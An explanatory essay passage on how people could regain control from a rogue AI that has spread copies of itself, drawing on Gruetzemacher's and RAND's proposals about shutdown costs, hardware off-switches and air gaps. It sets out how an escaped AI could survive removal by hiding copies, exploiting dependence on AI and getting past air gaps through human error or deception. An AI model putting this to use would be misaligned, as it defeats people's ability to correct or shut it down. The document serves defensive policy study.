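If an AI had made many copies of itself, people would be very unlikely to remove them all. Suppose it has hidden 1,000 copies and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one. They would expect to miss ten, and their chance of finding all of them would be about 1 in 23,000. To have even a 50% chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.93% chance of finding each. Once copies are widespread, the argument therefore reverses, because people have to find every copy while the AI no longer needs every copy to succeed. A surviving copy still needs suitable hardware, though, so people could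 keep it harmless for as long as they controlled access to enough chips.

RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed building an AI to hunt down the rogue one. Gruetzemacher warns that the hunter would probably need as much freedom as its target, so people would have a second AI to contain. A surer method is to replace the affected computers and networks, or leave them switched off indefinitely. Gruetzemacher thinks people are unlikely to do this unless the damage has already come close to threatening humanity's existence.

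### The cost of taking control back

Class 1 and 2 measures would do great harm themselves. Cutting off networks for days could break the supply chains for food and medicine, and cutting off power could endanger people who rely on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests using a measure only when the harm from the AI is at least roughly as great as the harm the measure would cause. Recovery would mean restarting services, restoring government and making sure nobody used the emergency to seize lasting power.

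If recovery would do so much harm that no government will accept it, the result in practice is the same as if recovery were impossible. Over-delegation therefore matters even if an AI escapes by purely technical means. The more hospitals, banks and power companies rely on AI, the more harm a shutdown would do, and the longer officials are likely to hesitate. An AI that was poor at resisting removal could then survive because people were afraid to try removing it.

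Gruetzemacher recommends two kinds of preparation. The first is to keep some forms of control out of software's reach. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission from systems under human control. Power stations could have physical off-switches that no hacker could disable. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, so people would not have to outthink a superintelligence. The second kind is to stockpile food and protect essential supplies, so that leaders would be less afraid of ordering a shutdown. This resembles the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and would also help in other disasters.

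*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* supports the general aim but finds the safeguards RAND proposes too weak. One is the air gap, which keeps a computer physically disconnected from other networks. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap to sabotage Iranian nuclear equipment, probably on a USB drive that someone carried in. An air gap is still an obstacle, because an AI would need a person or a device to cross it, but it can fail through human error and deception like any other barrier.

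Any such plan would also need international cooperation, which Gruetzemacher's framework largely leaves aside. If copies of an AI were running in a country that refused to shut them down, other governments would have to either leave them running or violate that country's sovereignty to remove them.
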